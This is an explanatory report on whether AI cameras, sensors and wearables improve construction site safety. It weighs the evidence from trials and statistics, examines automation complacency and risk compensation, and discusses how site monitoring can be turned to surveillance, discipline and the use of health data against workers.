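A study of a far simpler device found clearer evidence that an alarm can change what workers do. In *Ambient Intelligence to Improve Construction Site Safety* (2020), Panuwatwanich, Roongsrisoothiwong and colleagues fitted two microwave motion sensors, with lights and sirens, to a hoist landing on the 14th floor of an unfinished tower in Bangkok. Workers crossed the landing to get on and off the hoist. The landing had guardrails, but gaps at the sides worried the researchers.

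For the first week, the sensors counted movements near the gaps without sounding an alarm. At the start of the second week, the researchers explained the alarm to the workers and switched it on. They lost one day of data from each week to logging errors, leaving four days per week.

The sensors detected 7,258 movements in the four days without the alarm and 1,469 in the four days with it. After adjusting for the number of workers on site, the researchers calculated a drop of 78%. The highest daily rate with the alarm was less than half the lowest daily rate without it, so ordinary daily variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

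The alarm may not be the only cause of the improvement. The researchers had also just told everyone which areas were dangerous, and they had no comparison landing where workers heard the explanation but no alarm. The sensors could not tell one object from several, so the count measures movements, not people. Four days is also too short to show whether workers get used to the siren. Panuwatwanich and colleagues warn that people may gradually start to ignore it and return to their old habits.

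The trial did not measure injuries. Guardrails were in place, so most of those 7,258 movements probably carried little risk, and the 78% drop in movements may not have prevented any falls.

Still, the device warned people on the spot without a camera, and it stored only counts and times. A similar alarm at the fifth-floor edge could have warned the man without recording a clip for a manager to open that evening. But someone would have had to set it up when the crew removed the rail, and a person who remembered to do that might also have remembered to put up a temporary barrier.

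### Hong Kong's falling accident rate

Hong Kong has used monitoring on a much larger scale. In August 2026 the development secretary, Bernadette Linn, said construction accident rates had dropped by roughly 20% between 2023 and 2025, and largely credited the growing use of the Smart Site Safety System, RTHK reported. At the same event, the chairman of the Construction Industry Council, Thomas Ho, said the industry had already had 15 fatal accidents in 2026, as many as in all of 2025.

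The Labour Department's counts show the same split between accidents and deaths. Reported accidents fell by 20% in 2025 alone, while deaths rose from 14 to 21. (Ho's 15 fatal accidents in 2025 and the department's 21 deaths could both be right if some accidents killed more than one worker.)

The timing gives the government's explanation some support, since machine and crane alerts became compulsory on many private sites in stages from July 2024, shortly before the sharp fall in accidents. But anything else that changed in 2025 fits the timing equally well. Less building work, for example, would reduce the number of accidents without any new equipment. An accident rate per worker corrects for that, but not for a change in the kind of work, such as fewer foundations and more interior fitting.

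The Labour Department could test these explanations with more detailed figures. If the machine and crane alerts caused the fall, accidents involving machines and cranes should have dropped much more than cuts or strained backs. A slowdown in building would probably have reduced all of them. Public works had to adopt the full system in February 2023, well before private sites had to use any of it, so if the system reduces accidents, their rate should have started to improve earlier. RTHK's account of Linn's speech gives no such breakdown, so the 20% fall shows only that accidents declined around the time the systems were introduced.

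The deaths don't prove that the system has failed, either. If the risk had been the same in 2024 and 2025, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 14 and 21 deaths about three times in ten. The increase from 5 deaths in the first half of 2025 to 15 in the first half of 2026 is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 25. But with so many half-years to compare, an occasional gap that wide is likely even if the risk stays the same.

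The equipment may prevent common accidents but not fatal ones. Ho said that haste played a part in all 15 fatal accidents of 2026, with everyone from the top down to the foreman telling people to hurry up. An alert does not relieve that pressure. He also cited a council survey in which 14% of frontline workers and 6% of foremen said they did not routinely reassess risks as conditions changed.

### FYLD's 48%

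Workers using software from the London company FYLD record short videos each day about their tasks and safety concerns, and AI analyses the videos to help the crew and its managers anticipate risks. FYLD's chief executive, Shelley Copsey, said accidents and injuries fell by up to 48% in the company's case studies, 凤凰网 reports.

"Up to" means that 48% was the best result, and the best of several results can look good by chance. Suppose a vendor has ten customers who normally have ten injuries a year each, and its product does nothing. Each customer would still have about an 8% chance of seeing injuries fall by at least 48% from one year to the next, and the chance of this happening to at least one of the ten would be about 58%. If it did, the vendor could truthfully advertise a cut of up to 48%. To judge FYLD's claim, a buyer would need the results from all of FYLD's customers, including those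 whose injuries rose.

The infrastructure contractor Amey agreed in March 2026 to introduce the software for more than 2,500 field workers. The figures released from its three-month pilot measured use of the software but not changes in injuries, according to EconoTimes' *Amey Agrees to Deploy AI Risk Tools Across More Than 2,500 Workers* (2026). Three months would have been too short to measure injuries anyway. Heavy use still matters because the software cannot protect workers who ignore it.

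Billy Hare, a professor of construction management at Glasgow Caledonian University, told CNBC that research projects and pilots mostly focus on productivity and generally rest on the assumption that less time in danger means less risk. The software firm Bentley Systems, for example, says that a digital twin (a virtual model of a physical structure) cut site inspections on a railway project by 50% and manual surveys by 70%. Hare considers the assumption reasonable but wants evidence that the technology prevents accidents.

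The railway claim has the most convincing mechanism of these. A surveyor who works from a model in an office cannot be hit by a train, and this protection doesn't depend on an alarm sounding in time. In the hierarchy of controls, this comes close to removing the hazard for the surveyor, but it doesn't help the crew who still have to work on the track.

Hare also warned against crediting technology with the fall in British construction deaths from 35 to 25 in the year to March 2026. The 25 deaths are the lowest number on record, but slower economic growth could be the reason. As in Hong Kong, many things other than AI can change the total.

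### Injuries that nobody reports

All these figures except the deaths depend on somebody reporting an injury. Suppose 100 workers are hurt in each of two years, and employers record 80 injuries in the first year and 60 in the second. The official figure drops by 25%, although the sites are just as dangerous.

Britain's regulator warns that employers already under-report injuries substantially. Reporting could drop further if new equipment arrived together with a bonus for accident-free months, or if workers feared that reporting an injury would lead a manager to review the footage. The equipment would then appear to have reduced injuries.

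Monitoring can also raise the number of recorded incidents by uncovering ones that nobody reported. Steven Elsham, the head of the Dutch maintenance software firm Ultimo, described to CNBC a tool that searches work orders and shift logs for such incidents. In his example, damage to a warehouse door showed that a forklift had hit it, although nobody had reported a collision. A site that adopts such a tool may record more incidents in its first year even as it becomes safer. A manager who judges the tool by the number of recorded incidents would then get rid of it even though it was working.

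Monitoring that makes a site safer across the board should reduce both severe and minor injuries. If only minor injuries fall, reporting may have changed, because severe injuries are harder to hide. Hong Kong had 4.6 construction deaths per 1,000 reported accidents in 2024, 8.7 in 2025 and 13.7 in the first half of 2026. Employers reporting fewer minor accidents could explain this rise, but so could equipment that prevented only minor accidents, and the number of deaths is small enough that chance could have contributed a good deal.

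Better checks use records that the contractor doesn't control, such as hospital admissions, insurance claims or an anonymous survey of workers. A researcher can then see whether the contractor's figures and the outside ones rose or fell together.

### How many workers a trial would need

Injuries are rare enough on any one site that a convincing trial has to be large. Researchers usually want a study with 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. They also usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none. With two groups of equal size, the number of worker-years needed in each is roughly

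*n* = 7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ is the yearly injury rate per worker without monitoring, *r*₂ is the rate with it, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. A worker-year is one person working full time for a year.

American construction has 2.0 recordable injuries per 100 workers, so *r*₁ is 0.020. If monitoring cuts injuries by 30%, *r*₂ is 0.014, and each group needs about 7,400 worker-years. The unmonitored group would have about 148 injuries and the monitored group about 104. With much smaller groups, chance variation could easily hide a real difference.

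| Outcome | Rate without monitoring | Reduction to detect | Worker-years in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | 2.0 per 100 | 50% | 2,400 |
| Recordable injuries | 2.0 per 100 | 30% | 7,400 |
| Recordable injuries | 2.0 per 100 | 16% | 28,000 |
| Recordable injuries | 2.0 per 100 | 10% | 75,000 |
| Deaths | 9.2 per 100,000 | 30% | 1.6 million |

A 30% cut in injuries may be optimistic. Suppose the cameras cover the hazards behind 40% of a site's injuries, the software detects 80% of those hazards, and someone acts in time on half of the alerts. Monitoring would then prevent 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 16%, of all injuries. That would be well worth having, but a study would need nearly four times as many workers to detect it as to detect a 30% cut.

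These numbers also assume that workers' risks are independent of one another. But a camera covers a whole site, so researchers would have to assign the system to whole sites, as in the cluster-randomised trials that Cochrane recommends. Workers on the same site share a schedule, a foreman and the weather, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 workers from different sites. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of workers per site and *ρ* measures how alike their risks are. With 100 workers per site and a *ρ* of 0.01, the required sample nearly doubles. A trial to detect a 30% cut would need about 150 sites of that size in each group for a year.

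A large contractor could manage that over a few years, perhaps together with an insurer or a public client. No contractor could do the same for deaths, because the two groups would need 3.2 million worker-years in total, equal to about two-fifths of the full-time workforce implied by American construction employers' injury reports. If a firm says its cameras have reduced deaths on its own sites, the drop is almost certainly due to chance.

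Studies of leading indicators, such as movements near an edge, need far smaller samples than studies of injuries. The Bangkok researchers could detect a change within days because their sensors registered hundreds of events a day. But these events are a good substitute for injuries only if reducing them also reduces injuries, and that has to be tested too.

### What hospitals and roads can teach

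Outside construction, researchers have studied whether AI cameras that detect hazards also prevent accidents. The results differ, and the reasons are useful for construction.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, studied a cancer ward in a South Korean hospital. Ceiling cameras alerted the nurses' station if a patient was lying or sitting on the floor, squatting or bending at the waist. The researchers compared 3,002 admissions from the two years before the system was installed with 3,002 similar admissions from 2023 and 2024. Patients fell 20 times without the system and 17 times with it. Four of the falls without the system and six of the falls with it caused injuries. Neither difference was statistically significant.

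The study was too small to show that the system failed. By the formula above, detecting a 30% cut in falls would have taken about 115,000 patient-days in each group, and the researchers had roughly 16,000. The monitored group also had more patients at high risk of falling, and the earlier period included the pandemic, which may have changed how nurses watched their patients. The researchers counted falls from incident reports, which may omit unwitnessed falls in either period. They note earlier research suggesting that video can reveal falls that staff would otherwise miss, which would make a monitored ward look worse than it is.

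The software had detected 99.7% of falls in a separate performance test, but a patient lying on the floor has usually fallen already, so even perfect detection of that posture comes too late to prevent the fall. Lee and colleagues contrast the system with "virtual sitters", staff who watch a dozen or so patients on screens and intervene when one starts to do something risky. They cite a study in which sitters with AI support reduced falls by 59%, and another in which sitters without it reduced falls with injuries by 39% but did not change the total number of falls.

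On a construction site, an alarm that sounds when a worker has been lying still for 15 seconds may bring a first aider sooner, but it cannot prevent the fall. An alert about a missing guardrail can prevent a fall if somebody acts on it. A contractor who wants fewer injuries should ask how long before the harm each type of alert arrives, as well as how often it is correct.

The evidence for traffic cameras is better. Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, studied a large city in southern China that installed AI cameras at different junctions at different times. The new cameras recorded continuously and recognised many kinds of violation, whereas older ones took a picture only when a sensor triggered them. The researchers compared accidents near junctions with the new cameras to accidents near junctions with only old ones or none. A citywide drop in traffic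 would have affected both groups.

Accidents near the new cameras fell by an average of 8.3%, and the reduction lasted. The researchers found no sign that accidents had moved to junctions without cameras, or that drivers had shifted the risk to pedestrians. They estimate that installing the new cameras at every junction with traffic lights would have prevented 1,190 accidents a year, 379 of them with casualties.

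Results for other traffic cameras have varied. Among the earlier studies that Cheng and colleagues cite, one linked French speed cameras to 19.7% fewer crashes, one found 53% more injury crashes after a South Korean city introduced red-light cameras, and one found no evidence that red-light cameras in Houston had reduced total accidents. A success in one city is therefore weak evidence about cameras in general, even traffic cameras.

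The case that cameras reduce injuries is even weaker for building sites than for road junctions. A traffic camera stays at the same junction for years and enforces a few clear rules against the person who controls the vehicle. On a construction site, the hazards move every week, and the worker on camera often didn't create the danger he faces. A fine may persuade a driver to stop at the next red light, but disciplining a worker doesn't replace a missing guardrail. If site cameras did cut recordable injuries by 8.3%, a trial would need about 109,000 worker-years in each group to detect it.

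The traffic study's method would transfer to construction more easily than its result. Its accident counts came from the police rather than the camera vendor, and the gradual installation provided a comparison group. A contractor equipping 60 sites would probably also do so gradually. It could randomize the order and compare equipped sites with those still waiting, at little extra cost. It would have to define an injury before starting and get its counts from someone other than the vendor. Sixty sites would still be too few to detect a modest effect, so several contractors would need to use the same definitions and combine their results.

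## Do people take less care once a system is watching?

On a site without cameras, a supervisor walks the fifth-floor edge every morning, because if he doesn't find a missing guardrail, probably nobody will. Once the site installs cameras, he may keep walking the edge, which gives the site two ways to find a missing rail. Or he may wait in the office for an alert, leaving only the software, which may be worse at finding missing rails than he was.

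*Automation complacency* means checking less carefully because a machine seems to be checking already. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Site supervisors are in that position most of the day, for example when a delivery arrives while a concrete pour is running late.

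The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Complacency comes largely from how people ration their attention rather than from ignorance, and long experience with a system that is usually right gives them more reason to attend to other things.

This is why a good system leads to more complacency than a poor one. A supervisor might recheck 100 areas that the software passed as clear. If it missed a hazard in one area out of five, he finds about 20 hazards and keeps rechecking. If it missed one in 200, there is a 61% chance that he finds nothing, and he may reasonably decide to spend his time on other work. Once he stops rechecking, the misses go unnoticed because they produce no alert.

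People don't always stay vigilant when a system performs poorly, though. They can learn to ignore its alarms, and some keep relying on it to save effort for other tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people can do worse with an aid that is less than about 70 to 75% reliable than with no aid at all.

### The worker, the supervisor and the firm

A labourer who has heard a siren every time a loader came near may stop looking over his shoulder. He takes silence to mean he is safe, but the battery in his tag may be flat, or the loader may be a hired one without sensors. Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because the automation gave no warning. The labourer has every reason to be careful, since he is the one who would be hit, but he seldom knows which machines have sensors.

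The supervisor, by contrast, can be diligent and still miss hazards. He may clear every alert on the dashboard within minutes and never notice a scaffold with too few ties to the building, because no alert covers it. A second person at the dashboard may not help much. Parasuraman and Manzey found that *automation bias*, which includes missing problems the system doesn't flag and following its wrong advice, affects teams as well as individuals.

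A firm can cut inspections by changing the rota, even if everyone stays as attentive as before. This may have happened at the ConstructAI sites, where inspection hours fell by 60%. The cut could be sensible if most of those hours went on paperwork, but a supervisor who now covers twice as many floors cannot make up for it by being careful. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish *misuse* of automation, which is relying on it too much, from *abuse*, which is introducing it without regard for how it affects people's work. Andriescu, Battaglini and colleagues (2022) warn in *Smart digital monitoring systems for occupational safety and health*, a report for the EU's workplace safety agency, that monitoring can also blur responsibility for safety and shift it from the employer to the system.

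Researchers do not appear to have measured complacency on building sites with AI monitoring, so the case for it there is an inference from other settings. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, one of the closer studies, compared manual production units in industry with units where people worked alongside robots, and complacency was one of the operator perceptions it studied. But people who have stopped checking may not be aware of it, so self-reports could miss much of the effect. The inference is reasonable because construction supervisors have the competing tasks that produce complacency elsewhere, but the size of the effect is unknown.

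### A roof that nobody could fall from

Workers may also take more risks when they feel better protected, which psychologists call *risk compensation*. According to the theory, people have a level of risk they are comfortable with, and if a harness lowers the risk, they work faster or closer to the edge until it is back at that level.

Mohammadhasanzadeh (2020), who has since published as Hasanzadeh, tested this in a Virginia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies*. The 33 participants were students with at least a year of construction experience, according to Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*. They fixed shingles to a real piece of roof, sloped at 27 degrees, on the floor of a room with a suburban street projected around it. Wind and street noise added to the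 sense of being 20 feet (6 metres) up, and sensors tracked each student's head and ankles.

Each student did the job under three levels of protection, in random order. At the lowest level they had a hard hat, gloves and knee pads. The next added a fall-arrest system, which catches a worker who falls, and the highest added a guardrail. With more protection, the students stepped closer to the edge, leaned out over it more, spent longer exposed to a fall and had more near misses. The change was greatest with the guardrail. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, by De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, reports that the largest increase in risk-taking was 55%.

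An opposing theory holds that hazards distract workers, so a safer site should let them work both faster and more safely. The companion paper *Productivity-Safety Model* argues that feeling safe and wanting to work faster can together offset that gain.

However, the participants were students who knew they could not really fall. Going closer to an edge that has a guardrail is also partly sensible. If the rail cuts the number of falls per hour near the edge by 90%, and workers spend 55% more time there, total falls drop to 0.10 × 1.55, or about 16% of what they were. Workers would have to spend ten times as long near the edge to cancel the benefit. Hasanzadeh's thesis also cautions that the results do not mean safety measures are useless.

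Extra risk-taking can cancel out a weak protection more easily than a strong one. In the earlier example, monitoring prevented 16% of injuries. If workers responded by taking 19% more risk, that benefit would disappear, since 0.84 × 1.19 is about 1.00. A camera also can't physically stop a worker who leans too far, as a guardrail can.

A camera may not make workers feel protected, and some may feel watched and take more care. In the Bangkok trial by Panuwatwanich and colleagues, workers moved about much less near the edge once the alarm was on, at least for four days, which is the reverse of risk compensation. Hasanzadeh proposes location sensors and vibrating watches as a remedy, because they would remind workers that the danger is still there. The roof experiment did not test that idea, and workers might come to rely on the watch too.

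*Effect of Time Pressure and Cognitive Demand on Line Workers' Risk-Taking Behaviors*, by Pooladvand, Kiper and colleagues, describes a later experiment that added time pressure. In virtual reality, 33 students moved live but insulated power lines to new poles. They then had to do it in ten seconds less than their own normal time, and again with a memory task added, with extra pay if they succeeded. Their overall performance fell by 13% under time pressure and by 42% when the memory task was added.

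The researchers attribute this to risk compensation. The students' heart rates did not rise significantly under pressure, which suggested that they trusted the insulation and felt no extra risk. However, their skin conductance, another sign of stress, did rise. The lines were also insulated in every round, so the experiment cannot show whether the insulation made anyone more reckless. The performance score does not measure safety alone, because it included finishing on time and accuracy in the memory task. The safest conclusion is that people do dangerous work worse when they are rushed and distracted.

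### What the cameras do not count

Haste is hard to detect with a camera on a mast. Thomas Ho, the Hong Kong industry council chairman who blamed haste for the city's 15 fatal accidents up to August 2026, also said that many of the jobs were not urgent, RTHK reported. His rule was "No supervision, no work", and he urged managers to strengthen leadership on site. A supervisor who is there can call off a lift that isn't urgent, but someone watching a dashboard may see only that everyone is wearing a helmet.

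Software can easily count helmets and vests because they are bright, have a standard shape and appear in thousands of training images. Some hazards are harder to judge from images. Checking whether a scaffold can carry its load requires drawings and calculations, and whether a trench will hold depends on the soil, the water in it and the support behind the boards. Time pressure on site may come from a contract signed a year earlier. If the weekly report to head office is a chart of helmet violations, managers will put their effort into helmets, even if no one decided that trenches matter less.

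A made-up example shows how this could leave a site worse off. A site has 100 hazards in a month, 60 of a type that cameras can detect and 40 of a type they can't. An inspector working alone finds 60% of each group. The cameras find 80% of the hazards in the first group, whether or not the inspector also finds them.

| | Missed, of the 60 that cameras can detect | Missed, of the other 40 | Total missed |
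|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone, finding 60% | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Cameras, and the inspector still finds 60% | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Cameras, and the inspector finds 40% | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Cameras, and the inspector finds 20% | 10 | 32 | 42 |

The cameras nearly halve the number of missed hazards if the inspector is as careful as before. If he finds only 40%, more than half of that benefit is lost, and below about 23% the site misses more hazards than it did without cameras. The chart would still look good, because the site would be dealing with more of the hazards the chart shows. If the hazards that cameras cannot detect are also the deadlier ones, a smaller drop in the inspector's effort would do harm.

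### Removing the danger instead

Better supervision leaves the danger in place, and Kleiner (2026) argues for removing it in *Hazard prevention isn't enough. Construction must automate and eliminate danger*. Kleiner, who directs Virginia Tech's school of construction, considers some safety systems "so risky that they are bound to eventually fail".

If people on a site approach an unprotected edge 50 times a day, 250 days a year, they make 12,500 approaches a year. A system of cameras, alerts and human reactions that fails once in 10,000 approaches would then have a 71% chance of failing at least once in the year. Assembling a roof section on the ground removes many of those approaches.

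Defenders of monitoring can reply that a firm first has to know which dangers to remove. If most of a month's edge alerts come from the place where pallets land, the contractor could install a loading gate that always keeps a barrier between the workers and the drop. The contractor needs only the place, time and type of each alert to decide this, not the workers' names.

The reply is sound but incomplete. By the time alerts have accumulated on the fifth floor, the design is fixed, so the benefit goes to the floors above or the next building. The log also omits anything the cameras cannot detect. And a manager with a list of 120 harness violations may find it cheaper to send a reminder than to order a gate. A firm that justifies its cameras this way should be able to list the changes to the work that their data led to.

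Kleiner's approach also has limits, because people still have to set up and repair automated machines, often while working close to them. Sites can also do much to protect workers without robots or cameras. Loria (2026), in *How to create a 'sphere of safety' to protect workers from struck-bys*, reports an American safety panel's advice to secure overhead materials, keep people on foot away from heavy machines, and give the spotters who guide those machines clear rules for stopping work.

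### Losing the eye for hazards

A firm can restore cancelled inspections within a week if it still has people who know what to look for. Mazzariello (2026), in *Construction must preserve trades knowledge to know when AI is wrong*, describes a young tradesperson studying a drawing on a tablet. Every dimension is correct, but an experienced journeyman looks at the drawing, then at the wall, and says, usually correctly, that it won't work. Mazzariello, a union carpenter who runs operations for a contractor near Boston, wants apprenticeships to teach the new technology in a way that preserves this kind of knowledge.

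His example is about building a wall, but spotting hazards is probably similar. A foreman who has seen a trench slump may notice a crack in the ground that means nothing to a newcomer. He learned to spot it by looking, being wrong and having someone correct him. An apprentice who waits for alerts gets less of that practice, and none with hazards that never trigger an alert.

Construction lacks good evidence on whether people take less care once a system is watching, and the nearest evidence comes from medicine. The review *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that wrong AI prompts led radiologists and pathologists to raise more false positives and to reverse correct diagnoses. This shows that AI can lead people to override a skill they still have, but it is weaker evidence that the skill itself fades. People on construction sites may also have had limited skill to lose, since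 estimates suggest that people already fail to recognise up to 57% of hazards.

The trade magazine CONTRACTOR suggests having apprentices write down the errors in an AI-generated first draft, then discuss with a journeyman why a conclusion is wrong. For hazards, the reverse order would be better, with the apprentice walking the floor and writing down what he finds before he sees any alerts. Comparing his list with the alerts would then show him what he missed and show the firm what its software missed.

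### How to keep people checking

Inspectors, too, should walk the site before they open the dashboard, so that its alerts do not influence where they look. They could spend more of their time on scaffolds, trenches and temporary supports and less on helmets. The case for keeping inspections rests mostly on the reasoning in the table above, because the evidence that inspections reduce injuries is also limited.

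A firm can plant harmless test hazards, called *seeded tests*, to find out whether its inspectors have become complacent. Someone might hang an out-of-date inspection tag on a sound scaffold, or leave an unclipped harness on a mannequin behind a real barrier. The cameras should be able to detect some of the tests but not others. The firm counts how many the inspectors report before it installs the cameras and again some months later.

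This would take far less effort than a trial that counts injuries. Detecting a fall in the inspectors' success rate from 60% to 40%, with the usual 80% power, takes about

*n* = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

test hazards in each period. Ten sites could manage that with nine or ten each, although they would need somewhat more because results from the same inspector tend to be alike.

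Seeded tests may also keep people alert, since an inspector who knows there is something to find has a reason to look. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans. For building sites, the closest evidence comes from the experiment with the virtual street sweeper, which people checked far more often a week after it had "hit" them. That is encouraging, but a simulated collision teaches a much stronger lesson than missing a tag in a seeded test.

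Telling crews what the system cannot detect is even cheaper, but probably less effective. Huber and colleagues recommend building trust in AI safety technology, but more trust is the wrong aim if workers already overestimate what it covers. They need to know that the camera checks for helmets but not for clipped-on harnesses. However, Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a paper on partly self-driving cars, also questions whether education is enough. It notes that drivers can fool a system that checks for their hands by placing an object on the steering wheel. Similarly, a supervisor can tap "acknowledged" on an alert without going to check the hazard.

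Marking where the alarm's coverage ends, for example with a line on the floor, might work better than explaining it in a first-day briefing, because workers wouldn't have to remember it. But the marking would also show anyone who wants to skip their harness where they could do so unseen.

Hasanzadeh and her co-authors suggest telling workers about risk compensation, though they say nobody has yet tested whether this helps. They put more weight on giving workers a choice. In one study, pizza-delivery drivers at one store helped set a target of stopping fully at 80% or more of junctions, while managers at another store imposed the same target. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their indicators and seat belts more. Two pizza stores are weak evidence about building sites, but the result suggests that a crew that had a say in where the alarms go might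 take more care in places the alarms don't cover than a crew that had none.

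## What does monitoring do to the workers who are watched?

A worker who had no say in where the cameras went may still be glad of them when a loader is reversing towards him, but he may worry more about what happens to the recording afterwards. A worker could lose his place on the site because of what it shows. Employers could also tally workers' breaks, a foreman could decide against hiring someone because of a wristband reading, and a list of a worker's violations could be passed to his next site before he arrives. The technology for all of this exists, but evidence that it has hurt construction workers is patchy, and much of the research on monitoring comes from other kinds of work.

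### Discipline and dismissal

A manager who wants to punish a worker seen on an ordinary site camera first has to recognise him, but newer products identify him automatically. *Sitemetric AI camera monitors construction sites* (Rogerson, 2026) describes a camera from a Texas firm that links its footage to workers' badges, so every alert includes a badge number, an employer and a zone. Staff at a monitoring centre check the alert and notify access control officers on the site, who can get a worker away from an open edge within minutes. The same officers presumably also control whether he can enter the site the next day.

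False alerts do more harm when they are recorded against a named worker. In the earlier example with 20 cameras, 63% of the alerts were correct after a reviewer had screened them. At that rate, if errors were independent, a worker with three alerts on his record would have a 75% chance that at least one was false. In practice, a man whose harness is the same colour as his jacket might get false alerts every day while his workmates get none.

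In one documented case in construction, workers were disciplined for resisting cameras. InfraSource Services, an American gas pipeline installer, put surveillance cameras in its vehicles without bargaining with two unions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says* (2025). The unions also alleged that managers warned and suspended workers who covered the cameras. *NLRB Judge Dings Pipeline Co. For Forcing Cams On Workers* (Campbell, 2025) reports that a labour judge found both the installation and the punishments unlawful. The company appealed in December 2025, according to the NLRB docket, *InfraSource Services, LLC*.

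The case shows that a construction firm was prepared to suspend workers for covering a camera lens, but no AI alert was involved. There appears to be no published case of a construction worker losing their job because of an AI alert alone. This may be partly because workers whom the main contractor turns away at the gate have no dismissal to challenge.

### From safety to pace and breaks

*Function creep* is the use of data for a purpose other than the one the firm collected it for. It takes little technical effort on a construction site, because software that detects hazards usually has to find and follow people first. A tracker that checks whether "worker 3" enters an exclusion zone already has his position in every frame. If the firm stores those positions, a manager can use a simple search, with no further AI, to find how long he spent in the smoking area. At 12 frames a second, 10,800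 consecutive frames there make a 15-minute break.

The firm needs one more model to find out what someone is doing. National Taiwan University's *From individuals to crews, AI brings teamwork into construction productivity analysis* describes a system, published in 2025, that does this with ordinary site video. It labels what each worker is doing, such as hammering or pouring concrete. It then infers who is working together from workers' appearance and the distances between them, and labels what the whole crew is doing, such as placing reinforcing bars. The researchers trained and tested it on footage from sites in Taipei, and found that analysing crews separated productive work from idle time better than analysing only individuals.

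The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, was just over 73%. Suppose it recognised idle time with a precision and recall of 73% each, and a worker was idle for 60 minutes of his shift. The software would correctly report a total of 60 idle minutes, but he would have been working during 16 of those minutes, and it would have missed 16 minutes when he was idle. A planner who wants to know how much time a crew loses could still use that total, but a manager who uses a particular clip as proof of idleness would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

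Even a correct "idle" label doesn't show who was at fault. A worker standing still may be waiting for the crane, and the Taiwanese system has limited ability to track how an activity develops over time.

Safety alerts and worker surveillance differ in how much video the firm has to keep. A proximity alarm needs only the last second or two, while a record of workers' breaks needs the whole day. If the firm keeps the whole day's video anyway, little besides its own rules stops it from using the video to track breaks.

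Vendors often sell safety and productivity monitoring together. A Hong Kong start-up's camera platform, profiled by Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), checks for protective equipment and also tracks machinery and construction progress. CarryAI's product has alarms for both falls and idling, and Shenzhen's helmets record attendance. When a firm announces both purposes from the start, it isn't strictly function creep, though workers may dislike it just as much.

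In a clearer case from outside construction, an Ontario manufacturer dismissed a plant worker in a dispute over long breaks, with video as its only evidence, according to an arbitration document (Ontario Ministry of Labour, 2026). The firm had agreed with the union not to use its cameras to monitor productivity or to discipline anyone over it, but the agreement let it use recordings for safety events, theft, property damage and "misconduct". A manager can describe a 40-minute break as either low productivity or misconduct, so a promise with that exception protects workers less than it seems to.

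The law firm Fasken (2025) describes a Canadian dispute in which a union objected to AI cameras aimed at bus drivers. The cameras recorded continuously, even when the bus was not in service. The employer could also copy clips of incidents for training, sometimes without the driver's consent. Construction workers have reason to fear the same, but there seem to be no published cases of a contractor using safety footage to discipline someone for slow work.

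### Health data

In August 2023, the Housing Society, Hong Kong's second-largest public housing provider, was testing smart helmets and wristbands at a site in Kai Tak. Workers, especially those in high-risk areas such as lift shafts, had to wear them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Smart helmets, wristbands for construction workers*. The devices tracked location, body temperature, heart rate and blood pressure, and a control room analysed the data. Franki Yeung, the society's director of projects, said this would identify workers with heatstroke or other conditions so they could get immediate medical help.

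A heat alarm that tracks a worker's vital signs could save his life, because heatstroke can kill quickly. But months of the same readings could also point to high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The worker may not know he has either condition, or may have good reason to hide it from the people who decide whether to rehire him. Blood pressure is probably a better indicator of long-term illness than of heatstroke, so a firm that only wants a heat alarm has little reason to collect it.

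Employers can also infer workers' states of mind. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, lists assessing fatigue and monitoring workers' mental status among the uses of wearables in construction. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand Construction Workers?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and two other general models could recognise workers' emotions as well as their actions. Some wearables monitor sleep, and the EU's workplace safety agency warns that these can blur the line between work and private life, according to OHS Reps' *Digital Monitoring Systems*. For example, a worker who was up all night with a sick child might have to explain the reading to a foreman.

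The Housing Society's trial shows that firms collect health data on construction sites. There do not seem to be documented cases of anyone losing work because of such data, but these cases would be hard to find because a foreman does not have to give a reason for not calling a worker for the next job.

### Blame moves from the employer to the worker

Detectors mostly find workers' lapses. PYMNTS's *AI Spots Hard Hat Violations Before Supervisors Do* explains that each lapse leaves a timestamped, high-resolution image, which the firm can show to regulators and insurers. If a worker falls, the employer and its insurer start with images of that worker's mistake but not of anyone else's.

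Sorting records by person adds to the problem. ConstructAI's log in China, for example, attributed 929 violations to 168 workers. A worker's count depends heavily on the work they do. Suppose a roofer spends 150 hours a month near open edges and gets three alerts, while an electrician spends ten hours there and gets one. The roofer has the worse record, although the electrician got alerts five times as often per hour near an edge. A manager who chose workers for training by their number of alerts would mostly pick those with the most dangerous jobs.

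Some vendors turn such records into a score. Everguard's system has run at steel factories and construction sites. Its chief executive, Sandeep Pandya, told VentureBeat that personal information might be used for "worker safety scoring for long term coaching". He said employers make sure workers know about the sensors and accept them.

Os Keyes, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that workers sometimes cannot meet both safety rules and production targets. The monitoring system then records them breaking a rule, which gives managers an excuse to get rid of those they consider troublemakers. Keyes was talking about meatpacking, warehouses and shipping, but the pressure to hurry on building sites is at least as well known.

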